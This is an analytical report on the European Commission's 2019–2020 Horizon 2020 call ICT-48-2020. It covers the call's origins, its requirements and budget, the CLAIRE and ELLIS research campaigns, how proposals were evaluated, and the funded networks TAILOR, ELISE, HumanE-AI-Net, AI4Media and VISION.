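# The Horizon 2020 call ICT-48-2020 for networks of AI excellence centres

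## Why did the Commission decide to fund networks of AI research centres?

ICT-48-2020, "Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres", was a European Commission funding call that was open from 9 July to 13 November 2019 and offered €50 million. It funded four research networks (AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR) and one support action, VISION. The five projects ran from September 2020 to August 2024. The Commission uses "AI excellence centre" to mean a research centre with strong expertise in AI. A network of such centres is a consortium of research groups in several countries that share a research agenda, training and exchanges, while each group stays at its own university or institute.

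### How Horizon 2020 funding worked

The money came from Horizon 2020, the EU's research and innovation funding programme for 2014 to 2020. For each field, the Commission published a work programme setting out the topics, budgets and conditions for funding, and consortia wrote proposals to fit it. Drafts circulated beforehand, but the European Commission's *Scoping paper for the Horizon 2020 work programme 2018-2020* (2017) states that "only the adopted work programme will have legal value".

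A work programme groups its topics into calls. ICT-48-2020 was formally a topic within a much larger call, "Information and Communication Technologies", and the "2020" in its code is the budget year. But almost everyone, including the Commission, refers to it as a call because it had its own text and budget.

Each topic also specifies the types of grant on offer, called actions, and ICT-48-2020 had two. A research and innovation action (RIA) pays for research, while a coordination and support action (CSA) pays for supporting work such as events and outreach. A French ministry's table of open calls, *Programme de travail ICT 2018-2020 intégrant les appels 2019/2020*, lists €48 million for RIAs and €2 million for a CSA. The RIA money was for up to four networks, and the CSA was to coordinate them.

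### From two sentences to €50 million

In October 2017 the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state or government, invited the Commission to propose a European approach to AI. On 10 April 2018, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration promising to cooperate. The Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) (the 2018 Communication), on 25 April.

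The Commission devoted two sentences to excellence centres, under their own heading. Building on what member states were already doing, it would "support and strengthen AI excellence centres across Europe" and "encourage and facilitate their collaboration and networking". It did not specify a budget or a number of centres. In its plans for the budget after 2020, the Commission also mentioned "upgrading the pan-European network of AI excellence centres", although it had not yet set up such a network.

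The Commission had proposed to agree a plan with the member states by the end of 2018, and the European Council endorsed the idea in June. Officials from the member states, Norway, Switzerland and the Commission met several times between June and November, according to the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That short paper, dated 7 December, introduces a much longer annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which sets out the plan in detail.

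In the annex the Commission gave a budget for the networks for the first time, €50 million in 2020 through Horizon 2020. The networks would draw up joint research agendas and work on the scientific and industrial problems identified in them. Member states would map their national centres during 2019 and encourage their industries to take part. The Commission also promised to include common doctoral and postdoctoral programmes with an industrial focus in the 2020 call, hoping to keep researchers in Europe after their PhDs.

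The stated objective was cooperation among "the best research teams in Europe", but the Commission also promised to encourage geographical coverage in the networks. These aims can coexist, but they are in slight tension because a consortium that selects teams purely on scientific reputation will not necessarily have broad geographical coverage.

The Commission took its justification for the call almost word for word from the Coordinated Plan. The plan says Europe has "undeniable strengths with its many leading research centres", then states the need to join forces and reach "a critical mass through tighter networks". The European Commission's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* repeats these phrases and adds between them that "efforts are scattered".

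The insertion changes the argument somewhat. In the plan, the Commission described investment as low and fragmented relative to the United States and China, whereas the call text applies "fragmented" to research, warning of groups "working in isolation, with fragmented and duplicated efforts". Too little money and too little cooperation are separate problems, and a network grant mainly addresses the lack of cooperation.

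### The evidence behind the diagnosis

In the 2018 Communication, the Commission cited a count by the investment firm Atomico as evidence of Europe's scientific strength. Of the 100 research institutions with the most citations for AI papers, 32 were European, 30 American and 15 Chinese. The Coordinated Plan adds that the European Research Council, the EU's funder of basic research, had supported more than 150 AI projects.

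On investment the picture was much worse. The Commission cited estimates by the consultancy McKinsey for private investment in AI in 2016:

| Region | Private investment in AI, 2016 |
|---|---|
| Europe | €2.4–3.2 billion |
| Asia | €6.5–9.7 billion |
| North America | €12.1–18.6 billion |

North American companies and investors were spending five to six times as much on AI as European ones, and Asian ones about three times as much. The US government had also put around €970 million into unclassified AI research in 2016, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

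The Commission was also worried about brain drain. In the paper introducing the Coordinated Plan, it pointed to the 240,000 Europeans living in Silicon Valley in 2017, many of whom had come to the United States for technology jobs. This figure is a rough indicator at best, because it covers Europeans of every occupation, and AI researchers can only have been a small part of them.

None of these figures measures how much European research groups worked in isolation or duplicated one another's work. If anything, the citation count suggests that the groups were already doing well. The widest gap was in private capital, and €50 million in research grants could not have closed it.

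Researchers provided better support for the claim that effort was scattered. Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek, three computer scientists whose proposal is discussed below, described Europe's AI research in 2018 as "still fragmented". A group of machine learning researchers later complained of "separate islands of excellence". Both groups knew the field from the inside, but they were also campaigning for funding at the time, so they had an interest in making this claim.

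### How large the call was

In the 2018 Communication the Commission planned to raise its spending on AI under Horizon 2020 to around €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, which it described as an increase of around 70%. The percentage only makes sense as a yearly rate. Horizon 2020 had put about €1.1 billion into AI over the four years from 2014 to 2017, or €275 million a year, and the new plan averaged €500 million a year. (On these rounded figures the yearly rise is closer to 80%, while the total rises by only a little over a third.)

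The Commission explained in a footnote that it would finance the actions from the existing budget, subject to later revisions of the work programme. The €1.5 billion was supposed to help attract more than €20 billion of public and private investment across the EU by the end of 2020. This target was part of a wider ambition that the European Court of Auditors assessed critically in 2024.

The €50 million for ICT-48-2020 was about 3.3% of the €1.5 billion. It was about an eighth of the close to €400 million that the ICT work programme set aside for AI and robotics in 2020. The Commission planned to spend far more on bringing AI into use, with around €390 million in the Coordinated Plan for platforms and large-scale pilots in 2019 and 2020, in areas such as energy, healthcare and manufacturing.

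The Commission had already funded one attempt to connect the European AI community. In the 2018 Communication it promised an "AI-on-demand platform", a single online access point to AI knowledge, data, computing power, tools and algorithms, mainly for small businesses, companies outside the technology sector and public administrations. The AI4EU project built the first version. Its partners signed the grant agreement on 12 December 2018, five days after the Coordinated Plan appeared. According to the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the project had 79 partners in 21 countries. The French company Thales led it, and it received €20 million over three years.

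AI4EU and the networks were meant to complement each other from the start. In January 2019, as AI4EU was starting, EU Reporter reported that its team would work closely with "the future network of AI excellence centres". In July the Commission presented ICT-48-2020 as the next step after AI4EU in a long-term effort to unify the community (announcement reprinted in BayFOR's *AI Excellence in Europe*, 2019). The platform would make resources available, and the networks would supply much of the research to put on it.

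### What researchers had asked for

While the Commission was drafting its plans, two groups of researchers were campaigning for something bigger. On 24 April 2018, the day before the 2018 Communication, leading machine learning researchers published an open letter proposing a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS). The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) described the proposal as a vast multinational institute and compared its purpose with that of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

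The signatories modelled their own proposal on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which governments fund jointly and which runs laboratories in several countries. Under the proposal (ELLIS, 2018), partner countries would host laboratories at their best academic sites, with academic excellence as the only selection criterion. The laboratories would offer permanent posts, with a career path from the equivalent of assistant professor to full professor. Each could aim for around €100 million of infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years. The signatories considered existing funding structures too slow and wanted to begin in 2018.

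The second campaign had a broader membership. In June 2018 researchers launched the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE), under the motto "all of AI, all of Europe". Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, in *A European Vision for AI*, called for a network of laboratories, some of which would become designated centres of excellence, and a new central facility, the CLAIRE Hub. The Hub would have a large computing centre, robotics laboratories and technical support staff, but no permanent scientists. Researchers from across the network would come for limited periods to work together. Hoos and colleagues took CERN as a partial model but acknowledged that AI researchers, unlike physicists, mostly do not have to gather around one very expensive machine. They deliberately left the organisation and financing open.

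The two groups disagreed about what AI research should include. The ELLIS signatories wanted to concentrate on machine learning, in which a system learns from data, because they saw it as the main source of recent progress. CLAIRE's founders wanted to cover the whole field, including planning, search and the representation of knowledge, and argued that future applications would combine several techniques. The groups still agreed to endorse each other's proposals.

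CLAIRE and ELLIS both grew quickly. By March 2019 CLAIRE had over 250 research groups and institutes, according to Universiteit Leiden's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* (2019). ELLIS became a formal association on 6 December 2018 (ELLIS, 2018), one day before the Commission published the Coordinated Plan.

The dates only partly support the idea that the campaigns produced the call. The Commission had committed itself to networking excellence centres by 25 April 2018, a day after the ELLIS letter and almost two months before CLAIRE's launch. CLAIRE's founders presented their scheme as a way of carrying out the Commission's strategy, and CLAIRE described its approach as a bottom-up complement to the Commission's top-down process. The campaigns may well have influenced what the Commission added between April and December. The ELLIS letter, for instance,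 included a European doctoral programme before the Coordinated Plan did, which suggests influence but does not prove it.

The Commission chose to fund networks, which were much more modest than either proposal. A network grant requires no treaty, no building and no contest between cities to host it, and the Commission could offer one through an ordinary work programme. But the grant expires, and the researchers remain employees of their home institutions. The call text suggested up to €12 million per network, or €3 million a year over four years, which is a tenth of the annual budget that the ELLIS signatories had in mind for one mature laboratory.

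A network also could not do everything an institute might have done. In a later position paper, ELLIS listed the obstacles to keeping talent in Europe: uncompetitive salaries, heavy teaching loads, rigid institutions and a lack of critical mass. A grant for joint research and exchanges can help with critical mass, but it leaves salaries and teaching loads largely unchanged. ELLIS backed a proposal for the call, the future ELISE, but did not treat the call as a substitute for its own plan and kept pursuing an intergovernmental organisation by other routes.

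### When the topic entered the work programme

The networks were a late addition to Horizon 2020. Three months after the 2018 Communication, the European Commission adopted a revised ICT work programme, *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2018), dated 24 July 2018. Its provisional list of topics for 2020 includes one on consolidating the AI-on-demand platform and another on AI in manufacturing, but not ICT-48. The Commission noted that it would decide the 2020 parts during 2019.

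A French ministry's copy of the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* from May 2019 contains ICT-48-2020 under its final title. The copy is a draft for discussion with member states and carries a disclaimer that the Commission had neither adopted nor endorsed it. The topic must therefore have entered the drafts between late July 2018 and May 2019, most likely after 7 December 2018, when the Commission put the €50 million into the Coordinated Plan.

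The European Commission then formally adopted its *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020* (2019) on 2 July 2019, and the call opened one week later. The introduction to the 2018 version had no section on AI, but the 2019 introduction placed AI first among the technologies that cut across the programme.

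## What did the call ask applicants to do?

The text of ICT-48-2020 takes up about four of the 195 pages in the European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 5.i. Information and Communication Technologies* (2019). There the Commission explained why it wanted the networks, described the research grants (RIAs) and the support grant (CSA), and listed seven impacts it expected from them. Applicants had a little over four months to respond.

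Applicants also had to follow the general rules of Horizon 2020. The European Commission's *Horizon 2020 Work Programme 2018-2020 19. General Annexes* (2019) required an RIA to have at least three independent organisations, each in a different member state or associated country (a non-EU country that had joined the programme). A CSA needed only one organisation.

### Who should be in a network

The Commission would select up to four networks. It wanted "leading figures in AI from major excellent research centers" to drive each one and to bring in the best scientists "distributed all over Europe". That phrase was the call's only geographical condition on membership beyond the general minimum of three countries, although the Commission had promised in the Coordinated Plan to encourage geographical coverage. The call set no quota for countries with weaker research systems.

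Companies would have their research teams join the networks and their experts point out the technological limitations that kept AI out of industrial use. The Commission expected this advice to help define each network's research priorities.

Each network also had to show it had access to the resources it needed, such as data, high-performance computing, storage, robotics equipment, connected devices and support engineers. This favoured consortia with well-equipped members. It probably also helped keep the cost of large machines out of the grants, which could not have paid for many.

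### What a network had to do

The Commission listed eleven activities for the networks but left most of the methods to the applicants. The common research agenda was central. Each consortium had to choose important scientific or technological challenges "with industrial relevance", write a roadmap with targets, and explain how it would monitor progress. It could develop the roadmap further after the project started. Researchers would demonstrate their progress in use cases, practical problems on which they could test their methods, often with a company.

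Members would work together through joint projects and exchange programmes. They also had to pass on the latest knowledge to "all the academic and industrial AI laboratories in Europe". Other activities included turning new ideas into products or companies, for instance through incubators.

The Commission was more prescriptive about training. Every proposal had to include the doctoral and postdoctoral programmes with industry that the Commission had promised in the Coordinated Plan. The Commission hoped to turn the PhDs into a "world-recognised brand". It also suggested internships in industry for academic staff at all levels. But it did not say how many students a network should train or how much of the grant should go to them.

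Each network also had to work with the relevant Digital Innovation Hubs, organisations that help companies, especially smaller ones, to use digital technology. A hub might let a manufacturer test a new system before buying it, or introduce the manufacturer to a suitable supplier. The EU wanted every business to have a hub "at a working distance". The networks would give the hubs knowledge and tools, and learn from them what local companies needed.

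Each network would become a "virtual center of excellence" in its field, and together the networks would form a "virtual laboratory" that gave outsiders access to expertise. The Commission did not ask how the centers and the laboratory would continue after the grants ended. Elsewhere in the same work programme, however, it wanted the next AI-on-demand platform projects to work on the platform's long-term sustainability, and it required business plans for the innovation hubs it funded.

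### The four technology areas

The networks' joint projects had to address one or several of four areas:

- the foundations of AI, such as learning and reasoning, together with approaches to trusted AI
- the next generation of intelligent robots
- advanced perception, and interaction with people and environments
- AI at the edge (running on or near the device that collects the data, rather than in a distant data centre) and hardware for AI.

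There were four areas and up to four networks, but the Commission did not reserve a network for each area, so all four could have worked on foundations and none on hardware. In ICT-46-2020, a robotics topic in the same work programme, the Commission promised to fund at least one project in each of four core technologies. It made no such promise for ICT-48-2020, which gave applicants more freedom but did not guarantee that the networks would together cover the field.

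The words "safety, reliability, verifiability" occur once, in brackets, in the description of the first area, and the Commission did not define them. They are examples of what trusted AI includes, alongside explainable and unbiased AI, and the list ends with "etc." Since a network could choose its areas, a consortium could have applied with a programme on robots or AI chips and no dedicated safety research.

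The Commission expected the networks to contribute to "ethical and trustworthy" AI, which it called the trademark of AI made in Europe. In the introduction to the whole work programme, it also required EU-funded AI projects to comply with the ethical principles that EU institutions supported. But it did not give the networks a task comparable to the one in its topic on AI for manufacturing, where it told applicants to follow the principles of its expert group on AI and to develop recommendations for applying them in factories.

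None of the call's seven expected impacts mentions safety, trust or ethics. The European Commission told evaluators to consider how far a project would contribute to each impact listed under its topic. Evaluators could also credit other important benefits to society, so safety research could still help a proposal, but applicants had a stronger reason to write about European leadership than about verification.

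Some applicants gave trustworthy AI far more weight than it had in the call text. CLAIRE wanted a "highly visible focus" on it in a possible joint proposal with ELLIS, and reported that ELLIS did not. The negotiation failed, and this is only CLAIRE's account of it. Either approach would have fitted the call.

### Putting results on the AI-on-demand platform

The European Commission described the AI-on-demand platform as the "backbone" of the networks. The platform would offer them resources and connect them to the wider AI community. In return, the networks would use it to make their tools, algorithms and other resources available to everyone. Two of the call's seven expected impacts were to strengthen the platform with the projects' results and to persuade leading experts to contribute to it.

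The obligation was broad, but the Commission did not say which licences the networks should use, how soon they should share results, or who would maintain the software afterwards. A network could have met the wording by uploading research code that only the original laboratory could run.

Applicants also had to rely on a platform that the AI4EU project was still building. The Commission planned to fund the next stage through a separate topic, ICT-49-2020, which opened on 19 November 2019, six days after ICT-48-2020 closed. Consortia therefore promised to supply a platform without knowing who would run its next stage. But Cécile Huet, the deputy head of the Commission's robotics and AI unit, told applicants in *Robotics & AI in H2020* to expect continuity until at least 2027.

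### The support action

The CSA had four main tasks, none of them research. It would help the networks with events, exchanges between laboratories and the logistics of their calls for outside groups, so that they did not each have to organise these separately. It would also connect the networks with one another, the platform and the wider community, and help them present their work to industry, users and citizens.

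The Commission also wanted universities to teach AI to students outside information and communication technology (ICT), for example in law or medicine. The CSA's remaining task, which had little to do with running the networks, was to hold workshops with universities and companies to identify AI courses and modules suitable for non-ICT master's degrees, and ways of adding them. It did not have to teach the modules or persuade a set number of universities to adopt them.

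The call mentions diversity and gender only in this part of the text, with the qualifier "when relevant", although the European Commission listed gender among the topic's cross-cutting priorities on its funding portal.

CSA proposals were due on the same day as those for the networks, so CSA applicants had to design support for four projects without knowing which ones the Commission would choose. CLAIRE, which led one CSA proposal, approached every network consortium it knew of and collected letters of support.

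### How the money was divided

| | Networks (RIAs) | Support action (CSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | €48 million | €2 million |
| Projects expected | Up to four | One |
| Suggested grant | Up to €12 million each | Up to €2 million |
| Share of eligible costs covered | 100% | 100% |
| Money for third parties | At most 20% of the grant | Not provided for |
| Page limit for a proposal | 70 | 50 |

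Four grants of €12 million would have used up the €48 million budget exactly, but the suggested amounts were not binding. The Commission stated that it could select proposals "requesting other amounts", and Huet's slides mark the €12 million as indicative. Three grants of €16 million would also have used up the budget, which is one reason "up to four" did not guarantee four grants.

A network could choose to pass on up to 20% of its grant to outside groups through its own calls, as grants but not prizes. That was at most €2.4 million from a €12 million grant, or €9.6 million across four such networks. The European Commission's *Guidance note on financial support to third parties under H2020* gives a default maximum of €60,000 per recipient, which a consortium could exceed only if the work programme allowed it and the proposal justified it. The Commission gave no higher figure in the ICT-48-2020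 text. At €60,000 each, €2.4 million would pay for 40 grants.

Some notices about the call give a much larger budget than this topic had. One, on the European Commission's website for industrial clusters, puts it at over €690 million for the two types of action. That figure probably refers to the larger ICT call, for which the work programme lists €709 million in 2020.

### Could one grant do all of this?

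The Commission asked each network to do basic research, work with industry, train researchers and build a community. These tasks can support one another. A PhD student with one supervisor at a university and another in a company does research, receives training and connects the two organisations for one salary. The rules for RIAs also allowed basic and applied research in the same project.

Setting priorities was harder. The Commission called progress in critical technologies the "primary goal", but its launch announcement, which BayFOR reprinted, gave priority to PhD programmes, AI in university curricula and internships. Apart from the cap on third-party money, the Commission did not specify how a network should divide its budget. The networks also had to choose problems with industrial relevance and show progress in use cases, although work on the foundations of AI may take many years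 to find an application.

The funding was also small for so many tasks. Suppose a network had 30 partners and a €12 million grant over four years, and passed on the full 20% to outside groups. Each partner would have an average of €80,000 a year for all eleven activities, roughly enough for one researcher. A larger consortium would represent more of Europe but leave even less money for each member.

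The third-party money could not have reached all of Europe's laboratories either. If four networks had each awarded 40 grants of €60,000, they would have funded 160 groups, while CLAIRE alone had 341 member groups and institutions by December 2019. CLAIRE put their combined research budget at well over €300 million a year. Spread over four years, the whole €50 million would have added about 4% to that. CLAIRE called the funding "very limited", but one reason it took part was that many people expected the call to help lead to larger sums.

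The seven expected impacts gave applicants little help in choosing between the tasks. The Commission wanted the projects to:

- make Europe a "research powerhouse" for AI
- make Europe more attractive to scientists
- ensure European leadership in key research topics
- strengthen the AI-on-demand platform with new tools
- mobilise the community, including leading experts, to contribute to the platform
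- reinforce Europe's research capacity in AI
- pave the way for more AI education for professionals outside ICT.

None of the seven had a measurable target, a baseline or a deadline. Some would have been easy to measure, for example by counting the tools on the platform or the degrees with new AI modules. For the manufacturing topic, the Commission told applicants to provide "metrics, the baseline and targets", but it left this instruction out of ICT-48-2020. The networks did have to set targets in their own roadmaps, but each consortium could choose different ones, so meeting them would not show whether Europe had become a research powerhouse.

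This vagueness is defensible, because no one could have attributed a change in Europe's standing in AI to a single €12 million project, and a crude target, such as a number of publications, might have encouraged the wrong work. But the Commission could still have asked for a few common figures, such as how many PhD graduates stayed in Europe, since keeping them there was one of its stated ambitions.

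### How CERN read the text

The call offered so many tasks to choose from that a prospective applicant could tailor a proposal to its own needs. CERN staff, for example, sketched a possible proposal for discussion in internal slides titled *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, dated 2 September 2019.

CERN's summary of the call is mostly accurate. It includes the four networks at about €12 million each, the leading figures, the industrial partners and the emphasis on education. It somewhat overstates the call's focus when it describes "great interest" in trustable and explainable AI and in methods that preserve privacy. Trusted AI was part of one area out of four, and the call text does not mention privacy.

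CERN's motives were more local. Its departments and experiments were already doing AI research, often "at best effort", and staff wanted to organise and fund it. They also wanted to secure the skills and computing that future physics experiments would need, and to put scientific research on the same level as industrial uses of AI.

The Commission had described the networks as a shared facility offering "knowledge and expertise". CERN staff interpreted this as a facility for "user applications", with computing centres and data at the base, and algorithms, access tools and applications on top. Regional hubs would connect local users to it. For training, the staff planned to build on CERN's existing programmes and give priority to joint programmes with industry. Their slides contain a detailed plan for infrastructure but little of the common research agenda that the Commission had placed at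 the centre of a network's work.

People within CERN disagreed about what an AI centre of excellence was. The knowledge transfer group was developing its own, a place at CERN where companies could get advice. For applications outside physics, such as medicine, cars and farming, the slides suggest that "someone else should lead this part". Staff had talked to supercomputing centres, universities and technology companies, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft, although the Commission had justified the call by citing the need for European strategic autonomy. Ten weeks before the deadline, staff were still asking colleagues to suggest possible members.

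## Who applied, how were they judged, and who was funded?

Fourteen consortia applied to become one of the networks, and two applied for the support grant. The European Commission published these numbers on 15 November 2019, two days after the deadline. It later funded four of the 14 networks, a success rate of 29%, and one of the two support proposals. If each of the 14 networks had asked for the suggested €12 million, the total would have been €168 million, three and a half times the €48 million available.

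The success rate was similar in a call for research on emerging technologies that closed on the same day and included a theme on human-centric AI. The Commission selected 22 of that call's 87 eligible proposals, or 25%, according to *Résultats FETPROACT-EIC-05-2019* (2020), a summary by PCN FET, the French contact point for that programme.

Fourteen proposals is few compared with some other topics in the ICT work programme, such as the robotics topic ICT-46-2020, which drew 136 research proposals for €41.5 million. But each ICT-48-2020 proposal could represent dozens of organisations, and much of the competition took place earlier, when coordinators chose their partners. Linköping University (2020) reported that over 130 universities and other organisations had applied to join TAILOR, which accepted 55. Fredrik Heintz, its coordinator, said that he and his colleagues had considered quality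 and range of expertise but had also wanted "all of Europe to be represented". The Commission had asked the networks to bring in the best scientists from all over Europe.

### How the experts scored the proposals

The evaluation had a single stage, so each consortium submitted a full proposal at the deadline and could not revise it afterwards. The procedure came from the General Annexes to the work programme. Commission staff first checked that a proposal was complete and met the minimum conditions. Independent experts, normally at least three per proposal, then read it separately and agreed on common scores from 0 to 5 for three criteria:

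- **Excellence:** how clear the objectives were, how credible the methods were and, for research, how far the work went beyond existing knowledge.
- **Impact:** how much the project would contribute to the impacts listed in the call, and how well the consortium planned to spread and use its results.
- **Quality and efficiency of implementation:** how well the work plan, the management and the mix of partners suited the task.

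Excellence, impact and implementation were each scored out of 5 and had equal weight. A proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 out of 15 overall. A network with 5 for excellence, 5 for impact and 2.5 for implementation would have failed despite a total of 12.5, and one with 3 on every criterion would have failed because its total was only 9.

The experts then ranked the proposals that had passed, listing the networks and the support action separately, and the Commission funded proposals from the top of each list until the money ran out. The four winning networks each received about €12 million, which used up the research budget.

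This procedure did little to balance the call's four technology areas. The rules favoured a proposal for covering a subject missing from those ranked above it only when scores were tied. None of the four winners specialised in robots or AI hardware, the focus of two of the four areas. It is unclear whether any of the losing consortia had proposed such a network.

The Commission published an overview of the results on its funding portal on 7 April 2020, but the document is now hard to find. For another call with the same deadline, the European Commission's *Call results* gives the number of inadmissible, ineligible and above-threshold proposals for each topic. These figures are missing for ICT-48-2020, as are the scores and the names of the unsuccessful consortia. The ten unsuccessful proposals may therefore have been weak, or they may have been good but unfunded because no money was left.

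### From selection to launch

News of the result came out in March 2020. CRIL, a French computer science laboratory, published an early notice, *H2020 project TAILOR to build a European network of excellence in AI* (2020), on 13 March, four months after the deadline. Linköping University named all four networks on 19 March.

The winners were invited to prepare a grant agreement, the contract in which the partners and the Commission settle the final details of the work and budget. Horizon 2020 allowed five months from the application deadline to inform applicants and another three to sign, so agreements were due by 13 July 2020. The Commission signed the agreement for HumanE-AI-Net on 25 June, according to *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish-language article in CORDIS, the Commission's database of EU-funded research. The projects started on 1 September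 2020, almost ten months after the application deadline.

### How CLAIRE and ELLIS presented the result

Both research associations presented the outcome as their own success. CLAIRE pointed out that its members had coordinated four of the five winning proposals: TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media and VISION. Its press release, DFKI's *CLAIRE receives broad mandate and funding for shaping "AI made in Europe"*, calls this a "resounding success" that confirmed its leading role in European AI. ELLIS had initiated the fifth winner, ELISE. Aalto University's *The European Commission offers significant support to Europe's AI excellence* reports that ELISE received the highest scores of all the proposals.

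Both claims can be true, because one is about the number of coordinators and the other is about the ranking, but they prove less than the two sides suggested. CLAIRE already had over 350 member groups and institutions in 34 countries, so many of the likely coordinators belonged to it. HumanE-AI-Net also included members of ELLIS. Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of "seed funding"* describes three of the networks as "led by CLAIRE", which overstates the association's formal role. Linköping University says more accurately that CLAIRE members took the initiative for these networks.

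ELISE's scores also don't establish that machine learning is "at the core of modern AI research", as Aalto University suggested they did. The experts scored a particular plan and team, and they might have given a weaker machine learning proposal a low score. ELISE did not receive a larger grant than the other networks, despite its top scores.

The two sides were friendlier than these announcements might suggest. Bernhard Schölkopf, a member of the ELLIS board, congratulated the other winners and said that a diversity of approaches was "the key". Some institutions, such as the University of Oxford, were partners in both TAILOR and ELISE. CLAIRE described the €50 million as seed funding for much larger investments. Ana Paiva, who was on the leadership teams of CLAIRE and TAILOR, regretted that the "limited funding" would reach only part of Europe's AI research community.

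### The five projects

| Project | Coordinator | Focus | Organisations, with coordinator | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Linköping University, Sweden | Foundations of trustworthy AI | 59 | €12,000,000 |
| HumanE-AI-Net | DFKI, Germany | AI that works with people | 60 | €11,996,875 |
| ELISE | Aalto University, Finland | Machine learning | 30 | About €11.98 million |
| AI4Media | Centre for Research and Technology Hellas, Greece | AI for media and society | 33 | About €12 million (estimate) |
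| VISION | Leiden University, Netherlands | Coordination of the networks | 9 | €1,998,910 |

The TAILOR figure comes from the University of Bologna, a partner in the network. The ELISE figure is the overall budget given in *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*, a page by CIIRC CTU, an institute of the Czech Technical University in Prague. These two grants and HumanE-AI-Net's add up to about €36 million of the €48 million for networks, so AI4Media probably also received about €12 million.

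**TAILOR** set out to combine machine learning with optimisation, which searches for the best solution within given limits, such as the cheapest delivery route, and reasoning, which draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. In CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, the consortium blamed part of the public's distrust of AI on "black-box" systems that rely only on data. A combined system could, for instance, use machine learning to make a diagnosis, check it against written medical rules, and tell the doctor about any conflict.

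In its project summary, CORDIS's *Sistemas de IA fiables, seguros y transparentes*, the consortium called this integration "the only way" to achieve trustworthiness. This was a contestable hypothesis, since ELISE's researchers also wanted trustworthy AI but started from machine learning. The disagreement between CLAIRE and ELLIS about the scope of AI research thus continued in the funded networks.

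Linköping University's *TAILOR* lists four instruments: a strategic roadmap, a basic research programme, a connectivity fund, and collaboration activities such as exchanges and joint PhD supervision. The connectivity fund would pay for joint projects and extended research visits, and it was open to laboratories that had joined the network without becoming partners in the grant. About 100 laboratories had joined this way by early 2022.

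**HumanE-AI-Net** brought AI researchers together with specialists in human-computer interaction, cognitive science, social science and complexity science. Its coordinator, Paul Lukowicz, compared the technology he envisioned to an exoskeleton for the mind, which would help people do things better without replacing them. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* describes the main technical challenge as building AI that could "understand" people and behave appropriately in complex social settings.

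The consortium divided its research into microprojects, in each of which a small group of researchers from different disciplines worked on one problem. One group developed augmented reality glasses that show surgeons images of a pancreatic tumour during the operation. The consortium also planned summer schools, online courses, an industrial PhD programme and a "Virtual Laboratory" for sharing its results.

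**ELISE**, led by Samuel Kaski of Aalto University, built on the existing ELLIS network. Its largest training plan was a programme that aimed to recruit 200 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. It also planned a fellows programme for established scientists, workshops, and open calls for small and medium-sized companies. CORDIS's *Making Europe competitive in AI technology* reports 105 supporting organisations and 202 core contributors, but only 30 organisations were participants in the grant. That was about half as many as in TAILOR or HumanE-AI-Net, for almost the same money, which fits ELLIS's preference for concentrating on a smaller number of top groups.

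**AI4Media** was the only network organised around one sector. Led by Yiannis Kompatsiaris, it aimed to develop AI for the media and to address the risks that AI poses to society and politics. Its consortium had nine universities, nine research centres and 12 industrial partners, along with 35 associate members, according to CORDIS's *AI technology for an ethical and trustworthy European media landscape*. Focusing on a sector was slightly unusual because the call listed technologies, but it made the required use cases easier to find.

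Like the others, AI4Media planned a PhD programme. According to AI4Media (2023), it also set aside €1 million for 20 outside research or application projects, an average of €50,000 each. That was about 8% of its €12 million grant, well below the 20% the call allowed.

VISION was the support action for the four networks. Its coordinator, Holger Hoos, who also chaired CLAIRE's executive board, called the grant "an official mandate from the European Commission" to coordinate the effort. The grant paid for support but gave VISION no authority over the networks.

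VISION's partners gave it useful connections to other projects. CIIRC CTU's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI* lists as partners DFKI, which coordinated HumanE-AI-Net, and Thales, which had led the AI4EU platform project. University College Cork and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, were also in TAILOR, and CTU was in ELISE. The link to ELISE mattered because VISION had grown out of CLAIRE, while ELISE had been initiated by ELLIS, and the two now had to work together.

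### Why the partner counts and end dates differ

Sources differ on whether TAILOR had 54, 55 or 58 partners. The consortium had 55 when the Commission selected it in March 2020 and reported 54 after its first 18 months. CORDIS lists 58 participants plus the coordinator, or 59 organisations in total. Five of these are linked third parties, organisations that belong to or work closely with a partner and do part of its work without signing the grant agreement. Excluding them leaves 54.

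ELISE's 30 organisations include seven linked third parties. The remaining 23 match the number of "organizing nodes" given in CORDIS's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*. HumanE-AI-Net's 60 organisations include six linked third parties and two that left early.

The end dates probably differ because the Commission extended the three-year projects by a year. The University of Bologna gives TAILOR 36 months, ending on 31 August 2023, while Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *H2020* puts the end a year later. The same two dates appear for ELISE and VISION. The pandemic may have been the reason for an extension, since TAILOR held no physical project meetings in its first 18 months.

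VISION's extension apparently brought no extra money. CTU's page lists a duration of 36 months and Fondazione Bruno Kessler's page, *VISION*, lists 48, but both give the EU contribution as €1,998,910.

### What one partner could do with its share

A network grant could provide little money per organisation. HumanE-AI-Net's €11,996,875 averaged about €200,000 for each of the 60 organisations listed on CORDIS, or about €50,000 a year over four years. If the consortium had originally planned for three years, as TAILOR and ELISE seem to have done, it would have expected an average of about €67,000 a year for each organisation.

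Not all of this would have been available for research staff. Horizon 2020 paid overheads, such as buildings and administration, at a flat 25% of most direct costs. A partner with €50,000 therefore had about €40,000 for salaries, travel and equipment. In much of Europe that would pay for one PhD student, but in the more expensive countries it would cover only part of a postdoctoral researcher's salary. Such a budget suited short microprojects better than a permanent joint team.

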